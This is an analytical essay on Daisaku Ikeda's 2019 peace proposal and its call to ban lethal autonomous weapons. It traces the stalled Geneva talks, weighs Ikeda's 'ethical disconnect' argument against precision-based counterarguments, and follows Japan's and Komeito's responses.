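# Daisaku Ikeda's 2019 peace proposal and its call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons

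## Ikeda, Soka Gakkai International and the autonomous weapons debate up to 2018

The Japanese Buddhist leader Daisaku Ikeda published his *2019 Peace Proposal*, "Toward a New Era of Peace and Disarmament ...", on 26 January 2019. Most of the essay concerns nuclear weapons, but in the third of his concrete proposals Ikeda called for a treaty prohibiting all lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). These are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention, though states have not agreed on a binding definition. Campaigners usually call them killer robots. A coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had already been pressing for a ban since 2013, and governments had been discussing such weapons in Geneva since 2014.

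### Ikeda and his organisation

Ikeda (1928–2023) was the fifth son of Tokyo seaweed farmers. His four older brothers went to war as conscripts, and the eldest died in Burma. Ikeda later described his mother's grief as "the starting point of my activities for peace", according to the Deccan Herald's obituary, *Daisaku Ikeda, who led influential Japanese Buddhist group, passes away at 95*. After the war he met Josei Toda, who was rebuilding Soka Gakkai, a lay Buddhist society that Tsunesaburo Makiguchi had founded in 1930. Japan's wartime government had imprisoned both men, and Makiguchi died in prison. Ikeda became president of Soka Gakkai in 1960, aged 32, and in 1975 he set up Soka Gakkai International (SGI) as its worldwide umbrella body. SGI says it has 12 million members.

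Ikeda was also a disputed political figure. In 1964 he founded Komeito, a party with pacifist aims that in 2019 was the junior partner in Japan's government. *Ikeda Daisaku and Kōmeitō* (2023), an article by a veteran political journalist on the website Nippon.com, argues that Ikeda accepted the coalition in 1999 mainly to protect Soka Gakkai from political attack, and that the party's later compromises on defence made it hard for Komeito to be seen as the party of peace. Critics called Ikeda a cult leader, and he once apologised publicly for trying to stop the publication of a hostile book. He largely withdrew from public life after 2010. When the 2019 proposal appeared under his name, he was 91 and left the daily running of Soka Gakkai to others.

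The 40 peace proposals came out annually from 1983 to 2022, on 26 January, the anniversary of SGI's founding. Soka Gakkai International's *SGI Peace Proposals* describes them as a guide for its work at the UN and for its local organisations. The series began in the same year that SGI gained consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which gives an NGO a recognised place at UN meetings. In a 2008 interview reported in World Tribune's *For the Peace of Humankind*, Ikeda said he wrote the proposals as a "private citizen", not as an expert, in the hope of deepening discussion. The proposals have no legal force, and no government has to answer them. Their effect depends on readers and on what SGI's members and its staff at the UN do with them.

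### Toda's declaration of 1957

Ikeda traced his views on disarmament to a speech by Toda. On 8 September 1957, seven months before his death, Toda addressed 50,000 young members of Soka Gakkai in a stadium in Yokohama. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile a month earlier, and a movement against nuclear testing was growing around the world. Toda wanted to go further than a test ban. In his *Declaration Calling for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons*, he said he wanted to "rip out the claws that lie hidden" in the weapons. He argued that the citizens of the world have "an inviolable right to live" and that anyone who uses a nuclear weapon violates it, whatever their nationality and whether their side wins or loses. He declared that such people deserved the death penalty without exception.

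That last sentence is awkward for a Buddhist peace movement. In *Background*, a commentary on the speech, Soka Gakkai maintains that Toda opposed capital punishment, chose the words to shock, and meant to condemn the destructive tendencies in human life. That may well be what he intended, but it is his followers' later interpretation, and his words refer to people who use the bomb.

The better-known formula, that the enemy is a way of thinking, comes from Ikeda. In his 2009 proposal, which the Buddhist magazine Tricycle quotes, he wrote that the real enemy is "the ways of thinking that justify nuclear weapons", rather than the weapons or the states that own them. He meant a readiness to annihilate others once they look like a threat or an obstacle. He repeated the passage almost word for word in 2019 and presented it as continuing Toda's spirit. Toda's image of hidden claws suggests a similar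 idea, but Ikeda moved from punishing the users of a weapon to opposing a habit of mind.

In that form, the argument can also apply to other weapons. Anna Ikeda, who represents SGI at the UN, told Tricycle that if people destroyed every nuclear weapon without changing human tendencies, "it's going to be something else". By the same reasoning, any weapons treaty looks incomplete, since a ban can remove a weapon without changing the thinking behind it. Daisaku Ikeda responded to this problem by valuing treaties partly for the change of outlook that goes into making them, as he did when writing about the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

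### The convention in Geneva

Governments discussed LAWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The CCW is a framework treaty whose main text holds general provisions, while separate protocols ban or restrict particular kinds of weapons, such as mines or incendiary weapons. A joining state must accept at least two protocols but can choose which ones. Members can therefore add a protocol on a new weapon without reopening the others.

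States in the CCW take decisions by consensus, however. Before a session in August 2018, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), the NGO coalition, pointed out that any single state could oppose and potentially block a proposal to start negotiations. By contrast, 122 governments adopted the nuclear ban treaty by a vote in 2017, over the objections of the nuclear powers, which stayed away. The states that build autonomous weapons take part in the CCW, and each has what amounts to a veto.

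Supporters of a ban on LAWS often cite a 1995 protocol in which CCW members banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before such lasers had come into use in war. Human Rights Watch, in *Killer Robots Fail Key Moral, Legal Test* (2018), called the protocol a precedent for banning autonomous weapons in advance and attributed it largely to concerns under the Martens Clause. Under this rule of customary law, people in war keep the protection of "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience" even where no treaty covers their case. The protocol shows that CCW members can ban a weapon early, by consensus. It is less clear how far the precedent applies to autonomous weapons, because a blinding laser has a single intended effect that is easy to define in law, while autonomy is a way of choosing targets that engineers can build into many kinds of weapon.

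### From expert meetings to a negotiating group that did not negotiate

Governments first debated the subject at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, when Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban. Later that year CCW members told their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. Three such meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the end of 2016 the members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. The group is open to every CCW member, as well as to observer states, international organisations and NGOs. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the members deliberately left its mandate broad because after three years of talks they still held very different views of what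 the problem was.

Ikeda took up the subject in the year of the first expert meeting, in a dialogue with the peace scholar Kevin Clements. He said that robotic weapons, once ordered to attack, "automatically go on killing, without the intervention of human will" and with no possibility of conscience or remorse. He wanted states to outlaw them completely before any atrocity took place. Clements referred to the Campaign and stressed that the UN, diplomats and civil society would have to work together.

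In the same passage, which Soka Gakkai International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) quotes, Ikeda compared possessing robotic weapons to possessing nuclear weapons, arguing that both rest on "the cold logic of the utter and complete annihilation of assumed enemies". He was applying his 2009 formula to a new weapon, which it fits only loosely. A nuclear arsenal is designed to threaten whole cities, but an army might buy an autonomous weapon to destroy one radar station, and autonomy does not in itself imply annihilation. His point about conscience does not depend on the comparison, and it is the point he developed in 2019.

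At the GGE's second session, on 9–13 April 2018, delegates from 84 states discussed how to characterise the weapons, what part humans should keep in using them, and what to do about them. Wareham (2018) noted in *Report on Activities*, the Campaign's account of the week, that virtually every state that spoke stressed the need for human control over the use of force. Austria and others proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and a group of African states wanted one "at the earliest". But France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law, and some two dozen mostly European states saw no need for new law at the time. The session took no formal decisions.

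### The count of 26 states

Ikeda wrote in 2019 that representatives of 26 states had called for a total ban on LAWS at this April session. He cites Amnesty International's 27 August press release *UN: Decisive action needed to ban killer robots* (2018), which contains the same claim. The figure of 26 is sound, but it is not a count of the states that called for a total ban at that session.

The figure of 26 matches the total in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2018), dated 13 April, the last day of the session. That list is cumulative, starting with Pakistan in May 2013 and adding each state on the date it first backed a ban. Of the 26, only Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti joined during the April session. Three others, Bolivia, Ecuador and Zimbabwe, are missing from the UN's list of participants, which Wareham reproduces, so they cannot have called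 for a ban at the session.

China's delegation told the Campaign that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them. The Campaign includes China among the 26 states on its list, marked with an asterisk, but Amnesty mentions China's position separately, as if it were an addition to the 26. Excluding China and the three absentees leaves 22 states that could have called for a total ban that week. The actual number is probably slightly lower, because Wareham reports that most, but not all, of the earlier supporters repeated their position.

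The number was also out of date by the time Ikeda used it. El Salvador and Morocco had joined, and *Country Views on Killer Robots* lists 28 names in its edition of 22 November 2018. So he overstated what happened in April and slightly understated support in January. Neither error damages his case much. Under a consensus rule, the states that stayed off the list mattered more. In November the Campaign counted about a dozen states against a new treaty. Japan was on neither list, but the opponents included the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and South Korea, all of which Amnesty described as already developing autonomous weapons.

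At the August 2018 session, a majority of states called for a legally binding instrument, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but the group agreed only on a list of possible guiding principles and on continuing to explore options. At the CCW's annual meeting in November, Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States indicated that they would not support treaty negotiations. Amnesty International (2019) contrasted this with a December poll by Ipsos MORI, in which 59 per cent of respondents in Russia, 74 per cent in South Korea and 52 per cent in the United States opposed autonomous weapons. The Campaign paid for the poll, which had modest samples of 500 to 1,000 people per country.

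### Support outside the convention, and SGI's part in it

While the talks stalled, the call for a treaty gained backing elsewhere. In May 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, launched a Disarmament Agenda covering weapons from nuclear arsenals to small arms. Ikeda drew a good deal from it and welcomed its three aims, to save humanity, to save lives and to protect future generations, as a way past the usual language of state security. The agenda compares LAWS with older devices that work without an operator, such as the German V-1 flying bomb and the landmine. The new danger it identifies is that weapons with artificial intelligence might perform "unanticipated or unexplainable actions". In *UN seeks to retain human control over force* (2018), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots saw the agenda as further evidence that states wanted to move from talk to action.

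In September the European Parliament adopted a resolution, which Ikeda also cited, urging EU members to start negotiating a treaty to prohibit LAWS. The resolution did not bind member governments. Two months later, the opponents on the Campaign's list included Belgium, France, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, all EU members at the time. Austria was the only EU state among the 28 supporters of a ban.

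Soka Gakkai International (SGI) joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2018. In *Stopping Killer Robots*, SGI says it joined because it believes nobody should delegate life and death decisions to machines. By October the coalition had 85 member organisations in 41 countries, according to Asaro's (2018) *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee*. Ikeda's own organisation was therefore already a member when he praised the coalition's work three months later.

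That same October, SGI took the issue to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. On the 17th, it submitted two statements to the committee's vice-chair, Marissa Edwards of Guyana. SGI's own statement dealt largely with the nuclear ban treaty, but it also warned of the military threat from LAWS and objected that their use "undermines the principles of human autonomy, responsibility and dignity". The other came from Faith Communities Concerned about Nuclear Weapons, a loose alliance that had issued nine statements since 2014. Soka Gakkai International's *Faith Communities Call for Urgent Action toward Nuclear Abolition* (2018) notes that this tenth statement, with 14 Christian, Quaker, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist endorsers, was the first to mention LAWS.

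The Interfaith Observer's *Faith Communities Stand Together Regarding Nuclear Weapons* prints the interfaith text in full. The signatories doubted that LAWS could properly tell civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack was proportionate. They allowed that such weapons might reduce military casualties, but expected this to lower the threshold for using force and possibly increase harm to civilians. They also feared that opposing systems would react to each other faster than any human could intervene, so that a conflict might escalate by accident. Yet they asked only that the General Assembly support proposals for "substantive discussions in multilateral forums" on a treaty to prohibit LAWS. In January Ikeda went further and asked for a conference to negotiate one.

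## What the January 2019 proposal asked for and how it argued

The request for that conference takes up fewer than three pages of a 30-page essay. Ikeda organised the essay around three themes: a shared vision of a peaceful society, a "people-centered multilateralism" that gives priority to people facing the gravest threats, and a larger role for the young. He then made five concrete proposals. The first two, on nuclear weapons, called for a group of "friends" of the nuclear ban treaty to hold talks with states outside it, and for a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament in 2021. The third was the ban on LAWS, and the last two concerned water resources and universities.

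### The demand

Ikeda urged states to promptly convene a conference to negotiate a legally binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems, "comprehensively prohibiting the development and use of these systems". China, one of the 26 states he cited, wanted a narrower ban that covered only their use.

The wording leaves out production, possession and transfer. Ikeda included all three when he listed the nuclear ban treaty's prohibitions that April for the news agency IDN-InDepthNews, in *Eminent Buddhist Leader Urges Halt to Nuclear Weapons and Killer Robots* (2019). He presumably meant "comprehensively" to cover them, but read literally, the wording would let a state buy autonomous weapons and store them.

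Ikeda asked three groups to work together for the treaty: states already calling for a ban, states such as Japan that had said they would not develop the weapons, and the NGOs in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He did not include the countries developing LAWS. He proposed a forum where supporters of the nuclear ban treaty could talk to the nuclear powers, which had stayed out of it, but he suggested nothing similar for LAWS.

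### The ethical disconnect

Ikeda began with security, reporting a growing concern that the first deployment of LAWS would change the world as much as the arrival of nuclear weapons had. He also argued that combat without direct human intervention lowers the threshold for military action and so could badly undermine international humanitarian law. He did not explain why the threshold would fall. The interfaith statement of October 2018 had linked the lower threshold to fewer military casualties, but remotely piloted drones also reduce casualties, so this link does not show what is wrong with autonomy in particular.

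Ikeda next cited the Disarmament Agenda's warning about unpredictable AI. This objection does distinguish lethal autonomous weapons from the landmine and the V-1, but engineers could in principle answer it by making the weapons more predictable.

The most original part of Ikeda's argument concerns what he called an ethical disconnect. Armed drones already create a physical disconnect, because the people directing an attack are in a different place from the people under attack. Fully autonomous weapons would add an ethical one, "completely isolating the initiator of the attack from the actual combat operation". Ikeda thought the implications were in some ways more worrying than the military threat, and he asked governments to consider them "above and beyond" legal questions such as whether LAWS can spare civilians or would cause unnecessary suffering.

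The Japanese original, *平和と軍縮の新しき世紀を* (2019), is a little softer and does not clearly rank the disconnect first among Ikeda's objections. Where the English has "even greater concern", the Japanese means roughly "serious as the military threat is", and it introduces the disconnect as something to remember on top of the legal issues. In both versions, the objection would still apply to an autonomous weapon that obeyed every rule of war.

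### Weizsäcker's night march and his speech in Leningrad

To show what would be lost, Ikeda retold two stories from the memoirs of Richard von Weizsäcker, the first president of reunified Germany, who had fought against the Soviet Union as a young infantryman.

One night Weizsäcker was marching in a long, silent column when the men sensed another silent column coming towards them and realised it was Russian. Both sides had to keep calm. They felt their way past each other and nobody was hurt. They were supposed to kill each other, Weizsäcker wrote, yet "we would have preferred to embrace each other". Ikeda took the story to show that soldiers can hold back before an attack because they sense the humanity of the other side. He asked whether a weapon controlled by AI could ever do so, "even for a moment".

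The other story is about what can happen after a war. In 1973 Weizsäcker visited Leningrad as a West German member of parliament and went to the cemetery for the victims of the German siege. At a banquet that evening he told his hosts that he had taken part in the siege, and the room fell silent. He said that he and his comrades had known how the city was suffering, and that the visitors had come to help ensure that future generations would never go through the same thing. The mood gradually warmed. Ikeda visited the cemetery a year later, and when he mentioned it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who had been in the city during the siege, they talked frankly. Ikeda doubted that former enemies could meet in this way after a war fought by machines, since people might have no chance to feel remorse or to resolve personally to work for peace.

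Ikeda raised these points as questions in January, but by April he was asserting them. He told IDN-InDepthNews that there would be "no chance" of such complicated feelings arising, and that autonomous weapons could drastically limit the possibilities for reconciliation.

The stories do not fully support this. Weizsäcker wrote that the men on both sides "worried chiefly about their own survival", so fear probably did as much as fellow feeling to keep the two columns quiet. The siege is a bigger problem for Ikeda, because human soldiers with consciences carried it out and a huge number of people died. Remorse also does not depend entirely on having been at the front, since a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon may come to regret it bitterly. The night march does support the narrower claim that a person facing an enemy sometimes has a last chance not to fire, which a weapon that picks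 its own targets removes.

### Angulimāla and the Geneva Conventions

Much earlier in the essay, Ikeda tells a Buddhist story with a similar structure. Angulimāla, a feared killer, chases Shakyamuni, the Buddha, but cannot catch him and finally shouts at him to stop. "I have stopped," Shakyamuni replies. "You too should stop." He is referring to killing and the malice behind it. Angulimāla throws down his weapons and becomes a disciple. Later he sees a woman suffering in childbirth and walks away, feeling helpless. Shakyamuni sends him back to tell her that he has never knowingly taken a life since his rebirth as a seeker of the noble path, and to wish her and the child well by that truth. She gives birth safely.

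Ikeda read the story as a remedy for what Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist and the president's elder brother, had called "peacelessness", an illness of the soul that calls for healing rather than condemnation. Angulimāla recognises his own malice and then becomes someone who saves lives. Ikeda does not apply the story to LAWS directly, but the two war stories follow the same course as this one, from holding back to making peace. Angulimāla can stop because he can understand what he has been doing, and the parallel helps explain why Ikeda cared so much about conscience in a weapon's user.

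Ikeda found the same intention in the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The preparatory work included plans for safe zones for women, children, the sick and the elderly, and the negotiating states declared their "earnest hope" that governments would never have to apply the conventions. He warned that if people forget this origin, they will go on justifying anything that does not break the letter of the law. He thought this especially important for LAWS.

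This seems fair as history, but it does not settle which weapons to ban. The drafters hoped for peace but wrote detailed rules for war because they knew wars might come. Once a war has begun, it matters a great deal which weapons kill fewer civilians.

### The case that autonomous weapons could spare civilians

Supporters of the technology start from that question. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for the April 2018 session, sets out their case and argues that an accurate weapon needs fewer shots and a smaller warhead. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge for seven years with hundreds of bombs before a handful of laser-guided ones destroyed it. The CBU-105, a newer bomb, releases submunitions that use sensors to find individual tanks and armoured vehicles, instead of scattering unguided explosives.

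The American paper also describes a defensive system, the land-based Phalanx, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. This gives soldiers time to think before they fire back into an area where civilians may be. Other mechanisms can make a munition destroy or disable itself if it misses. The United States concluded that governments should encourage such innovation, not "stigmatize or ban" it. In another working paper from March 2019, the United States (2019) added that the technology could help investigators examine possible violations and could record where unexploded munitions lie.

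Most of these examples show the value of good guidance, which is different from letting a machine choose what to attack. People chose the Thanh Hoa bridge as a target, and the American paper describes guided missiles as finding the target "that the human operator intends to hit". The CBU-105 and the Phalanx come closer to LAWS, but they are designed to hit vehicles and projectiles, which are much easier to tell apart from civilians than enemy soldiers are.

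One of the paper's forecasts now has some evidence against it. The United States had expected AI analysis of surveillance video, under a programme called Project Maven, to make commanders more aware of civilians. Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Harm increased after the AI was introduced. The AI helped with targeting and was not an autonomous weapon, and the increase may have had other causes. But the findings suggest that nobody should take the humanitarian benefit for granted.

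The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose research the US Army partly funded, made a bolder case in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, arguing that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". Soldiers commit atrocities out of revenge, frustration and fear, and sometimes because they enjoy the power to kill. A robot need not have these feelings. It also need not protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure who somebody is, where a frightened soldier might shoot. It would not have to share the human habit of making new information fit existing beliefs, either. Arkin cites the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case where this habit is thought to have been to blame.

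Arkin argued that if robots could follow the law of war better than soldiers do, there might even be a moral duty to use them. His laboratory had only a prototype that it had tested in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily". The unsolved problems included recognising when a soldier is wounded or surrendering. He favoured a moratorium on deployment until the weapons met international standards, and said he was not averse to an outright ban, though he doubted that anyone could enforce one. In a later article, he limited the weapons to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, and to high-intensity war between states. The targets in those missions are people, so his argument bears on Ikeda's more directly than the American examples do.

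### Ikeda's replies

Ikeda answered the precision argument in the April interview without mentioning Arkin. He said it reflected "the same kind of mentality" as attempts to develop "clean" and "smart" nuclear weapons, and he rejected any distinction between "good" and "bad" LAWS as contrary to the spirit of humanitarian law.

Ikeda's comparison with "clean" nuclear weapons has some force as a warning. A government that believes its weapon is clean may be quicker to use it, so more people could die overall even if each attack killed fewer. The comparison is a weak reply to the claim that autonomous weapons would spare civilians, because a "clean" nuclear weapon would still be enormously destructive, whereas an autonomous weapon aimed at one vehicle might kill fewer bystanders than the alternative. Ikeda offered no evidence about whether it would.

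Ikeda and Arkin both describe a machine without feelings, but Ikeda is thinking of the soldier who hesitates, and Arkin of the soldier who panics or takes revenge. Which matters more depends partly on how often soldiers spare people out of compassion and how often they kill out of fear or anger, and neither man tries to estimate this. Arkin's robot would also hold fire more often than Ikeda assumes, but only because it was programmed to, without any sense of the other person's humanity.

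That would probably not be enough for Ikeda, who told IDN-InDepthNews that the disconnect "blatantly goes against human dignity and the right to life". The philosophical paper *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* offers a different standard, under which an autonomous weapon shows basic respect for dignity if it acts as a responsible combatant would. It must attack only out of military necessity, distinguish combatants from others, never target non-combatants and keep incidental harm to a minimum. The standard doesn't require the weapon to have a conscience, so better engineering could in theory meet it, though that still wouldn't satisfy Ikeda. The real disagreement seems to be about what respect for dignity requires, which casualty figures alone cannot resolve.

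He also replied to people who thought it too hard to ban weapons that were still in development, citing the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent.

### Mines, missiles and the scope of the argument

If LAWS are objectionable because they separate the attacker from the fighting, so are many older weapons. A soldier who lays a landmine may be hundreds of miles away, or dead, when somebody steps on it. Ikeda's definition of the ethical disconnect therefore fits a mine at least as well as a robot. He distinguishes LAWS from mines by the unpredictability of AI, but that is a separate argument. He could accept that his objection also applies to mines, since he praised the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

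Long-range missiles are a harder case for Ikeda's argument because the crew that launches one may never see the target. If distance from the fighting is enough to make a weapon wrong, his argument also applies to a good part of every modern arsenal. He could reply that somebody still chose the target and could have decided against it. That would fit his distinction between physical and ethical disconnects, and it would mean that the wrong lies in the absence of a human decision about a particular target, wherever the person is.

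On this reading, the argument applies most clearly to weapons that select people as targets. It barely applies to a Phalanx firing at a rocket, because the rocket carries nobody to embrace or seek forgiveness from. An autonomous attack on a tank is somewhere in between, because tanks have crews. Ikeda's call for a ban on all LAWS is therefore broader than his best argument supports.

### Definition, verification and forum

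A narrower ban would have required a definition, and Ikeda gave none. He wrote of LAWS, AI weapons, killer robots and fully autonomous weapon systems as if they were the same thing. In 2019 governments and experts used these terms very differently. Arkin called a weapon autonomous if it could designate and engage a target without further human intervention after receiving its task, and he listed systems that already did so. According to the legal website Lawfare, the United Kingdom doubted that LAWS would ever exist. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Tan still described a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

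In the interview, Ikeda quoted the International Committee of the Red Cross as saying that human control was essential in a weapon's development, activation and operation. He offered this as a useful basis for further discussion, but did not use it to define the weapons to be banned as those that do not allow such control.

Ikeda also did not discuss verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software change could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous. He did not say which forum should host the negotiating conference either. The precedent of the blinding lasers suggests the CCW, with its consensus rule, while the three groups he appealed to suggest a separate process like the one that produced the nuclear ban, which the main military powers could ignore.

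Some vagueness is reasonable in a peace proposal, which is not a draft treaty, but for nuclear weapons Ikeda proposed specific meetings, with dates and agendas. The missing definition matters most, because without it readers cannot check a factual claim he relied on.

### Whether anyone had deployed such weapons

Ikeda wrote in January 2019 that lethal autonomous weapons systems "have yet to be deployed", and he repeated this in April. The Japanese text says more precisely that they had not reached operational deployment.

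On a broad definition this was already wrong, because several armies had LAWS well before 2019. Arkin had named the Patriot missile system, the Phalanx on warships, anti-tank mines and some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find something to attack, as existing examples. He quoted the US Navy, which described the Phalanx as able to autonomously search for, track and engage targets and then assess whether it has destroyed them. The United States likewise called the land-based version a defensive autonomous weapon.

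Ikeda evidently meant a weapon in which AI directs the fighting against human beings. On that reading, his statement was reasonable in 2019 but is no longer accurate in 2026.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants. This was probably the first time autonomous drones had killed people. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". His remark comes close to what Ikeda meant by an ethical disconnect, because the person launching the drones chooses an area but does not decide which people in it to attack. However, a news report that Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites describes the attack as a one-time test.

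On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this and several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, adds that the drone carried a small Nvidia computer, a model not sold in Russia but available from resellers. The investigators belong to one side in the war, and because the drone crashed before reaching the petrol station, the three deaths do not show that AI selected those people. Even so, such evidence from several wrecks would suggest more than a single experiment.

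McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worried in September that battlefield incentives would completely stop humans from choosing targets, which implies that humans still chose some. But it is probably too late for a ban "before any atrocity takes place", as Ikeda put it in the interview, so the blinding laser precedent is probably much less useful. The treaties on landmines and cluster bombs, which he also admired, may be better models now, because states agreed to them after armies had used those weapons for decades.

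## What followed in Geneva, in Japan and among campaigners, 2019 to 2023

Ikeda's proposal seems to have barely figured in the Japanese debate on autonomous weapons. *International Regulation of “Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems” (LAWS)* (Akimoto, 2019), a study of that debate published in late 2019, discusses ministers, members of parliament, academics, Elon Musk and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but not Ikeda. The April interview with IDN-InDepthNews did put the proposal before readers outside SGI, but IDN and SGI ran a joint media project on nuclear disarmament, so the interview is weak evidence of independent interest.

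The governments and NGOs to which Ikeda had appealed all had a chance to act within weeks, whether or not they had read him.

### The Geneva sessions of 2019

The Group of Governmental Experts met in March and August 2019 for a total of seven days, plus three days of informal sessions. Many states again asked for a binding instrument. Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States replied that existing humanitarian law was enough, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin. France and Germany wanted a political declaration that might lead to a code of conduct. Portugal suggested a document setting out how current law applies, like the one governments drew up in 2008 for private military companies.

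Much of the legal argument concerned weapons reviews. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that acquires a new weapon to check whether using it would be lawful. Many delegations thought better reviews would help. Austria objected that each state conducts them at its own discretion, so they do not produce a common standard. A group of scientists added that machine learning is hard to review.

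Russia agreed with the United States that greater precision would help armies obey the law. Brazil answered that LAWS would weaken the idea that people are legally responsible for their choices. At a late-night session in August, Russia insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of LAWS, because many existing weapons have it. A year earlier it had wanted the group to discuss only future systems with advanced AI, and under either position a treaty would not cover existing weapons.

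Some delegates asked whether the talks should concentrate on weapons used against people, which is where Ikeda's argument is strongest. Ireland and others thought the distinction irrelevant.

The sharpest dispute over wording concerned "human control", the term that most states used. Australia and the United States complained that people could interpret "control" in different and even contradictory ways. The Americans preferred "human judgement", and the group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its final report at their insistence, despite criticism from Brazil and Costa Rica. The wording matters because a commander can exercise judgement in deciding to launch a weapon without controlling what it attacks afterwards. This is roughly what Ikeda called an ethical disconnect. Austria, Brazil and Mexico came closest to his view, arguing that ethics requires direct human agency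 in decisions to use force.

### The eleven guiding principles

The group did agree on eleven guiding principles. Ten dated from 2018, and CCW members adopted all eleven in November 2019.

Under the principles, humanitarian law applies fully to LAWS, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. They should also review the legality of new weapons, assess risks during design and testing, and guard against hacking and terrorists getting hold of the technology. Under the new eleventh principle, "human–machine interaction" should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with the law.

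The list does not define or prohibit LAWS. It also does not specify how much control a person must have, or when. Human–machine interaction "may take various forms" and can happen at various stages of a weapon's life. A government could therefore argue that it had met the standard by programming and testing a weapon carefully, and then let the weapon choose its own targets.

Ethics appears only in the introduction, which says that "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group's work. None of the eleven principles sets an ethical limit beyond what the law requires, so the list largely leaves Ikeda's main objection unaddressed.

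Several of them suited opponents of a treaty. Under one, states should consider how the technology might help them comply with humanitarian law, as the United States had argued. Another describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the issue, which helped governments that wanted to keep the talks under the consensus rule. But supporters of a treaty also gained something. The major military powers had now accepted in writing that responsibility stays with people, and campaigners could ask what a state must do to ensure that it does.

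In November CCW members argued about what the group should do next. The chair and many states wanted it to develop rules as well as clarify and consider them. Russia objected but eventually gave way. Russia was also alone in opposing 30 days of meetings over the next two years, citing the convention's poor finances. It got much of what it wanted, as members agreed to ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021.

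By then Wareham counted 30 states in favour of a ban. Only two of them, Jordan and Namibia, had joined since Ikeda made his proposal. The Campaign threatened to take the issue to another forum if the talks had made no major progress by 2021. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin thought this would need a state willing to lead the process and help pay for it, and it was unclear which state could do so.

### Komeito's request

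Japan might have seemed a candidate to support a ban because it had advanced robotics, a pacifist constitution and a governing party, Komeito, with roots in Ikeda's movement, Soka Gakkai. Komeito had been formally separate from Soka Gakkai since 1970, but the movement's members remained its main base of support. It was the junior partner in government to the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP).

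Komeito had taken up LAWS before Ikeda's proposal. Kiyohiko Toyama, a Komeito member of parliament, questioned ministers about them three times in 2018, starting in February, and argued that states should regulate the weapons before anyone completed them. According to Akimoto, a member of the small Party for Future Generations asked the first parliamentary question about LAWS in April 2015. In December 2017 Kuniko Inoguchi of the LDP, a former disarmament ambassador, suggested a legal ban through a sixth protocol to the CCW.

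On 11 March 2019, six weeks after Ikeda's proposal, a Komeito project team asked Foreign Minister Taro Kono to take the lead on international regulation. It wanted the CCW to agree on something like a political declaration or a code of conduct. Neither would be legally binding, so the party was asking for less than either Ikeda or Inoguchi.

Komeito's manifesto for that summer's upper house election repeated the aim in more detail. The party wanted a concrete document from the CCW that did not rule out a binding one later. It also promised to take Japan's security into account and to take part "actively and constructively" in making international rules. Kono had used almost the same words in reply to Toyama in November. The manifesto's language is closer to the foreign ministry's than to that of Ikeda, the party's founder.

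There was a reasonable case for the modest approach. Akimoto points out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not binding either, but that states later turned it into a treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. That took until 1966, however, and weapons software changes faster than human rights law. The modest approach was not clearly more achievable, either. Wareham reports that Russia and the United States opposed both political and legal measures at the November meeting.

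### What the Japanese government said

For a few days in March 2019, the Japanese government seemed ready to go further. Officials told Kyodo News that Japan would back regulation and had not ruled out working towards a global ban. *Japan to back int'l efforts to regulate AI-equipped 'killer robots'* (2019) presented this as a change of policy and quoted one source as saying Japan wanted to change the "flow of the argument".

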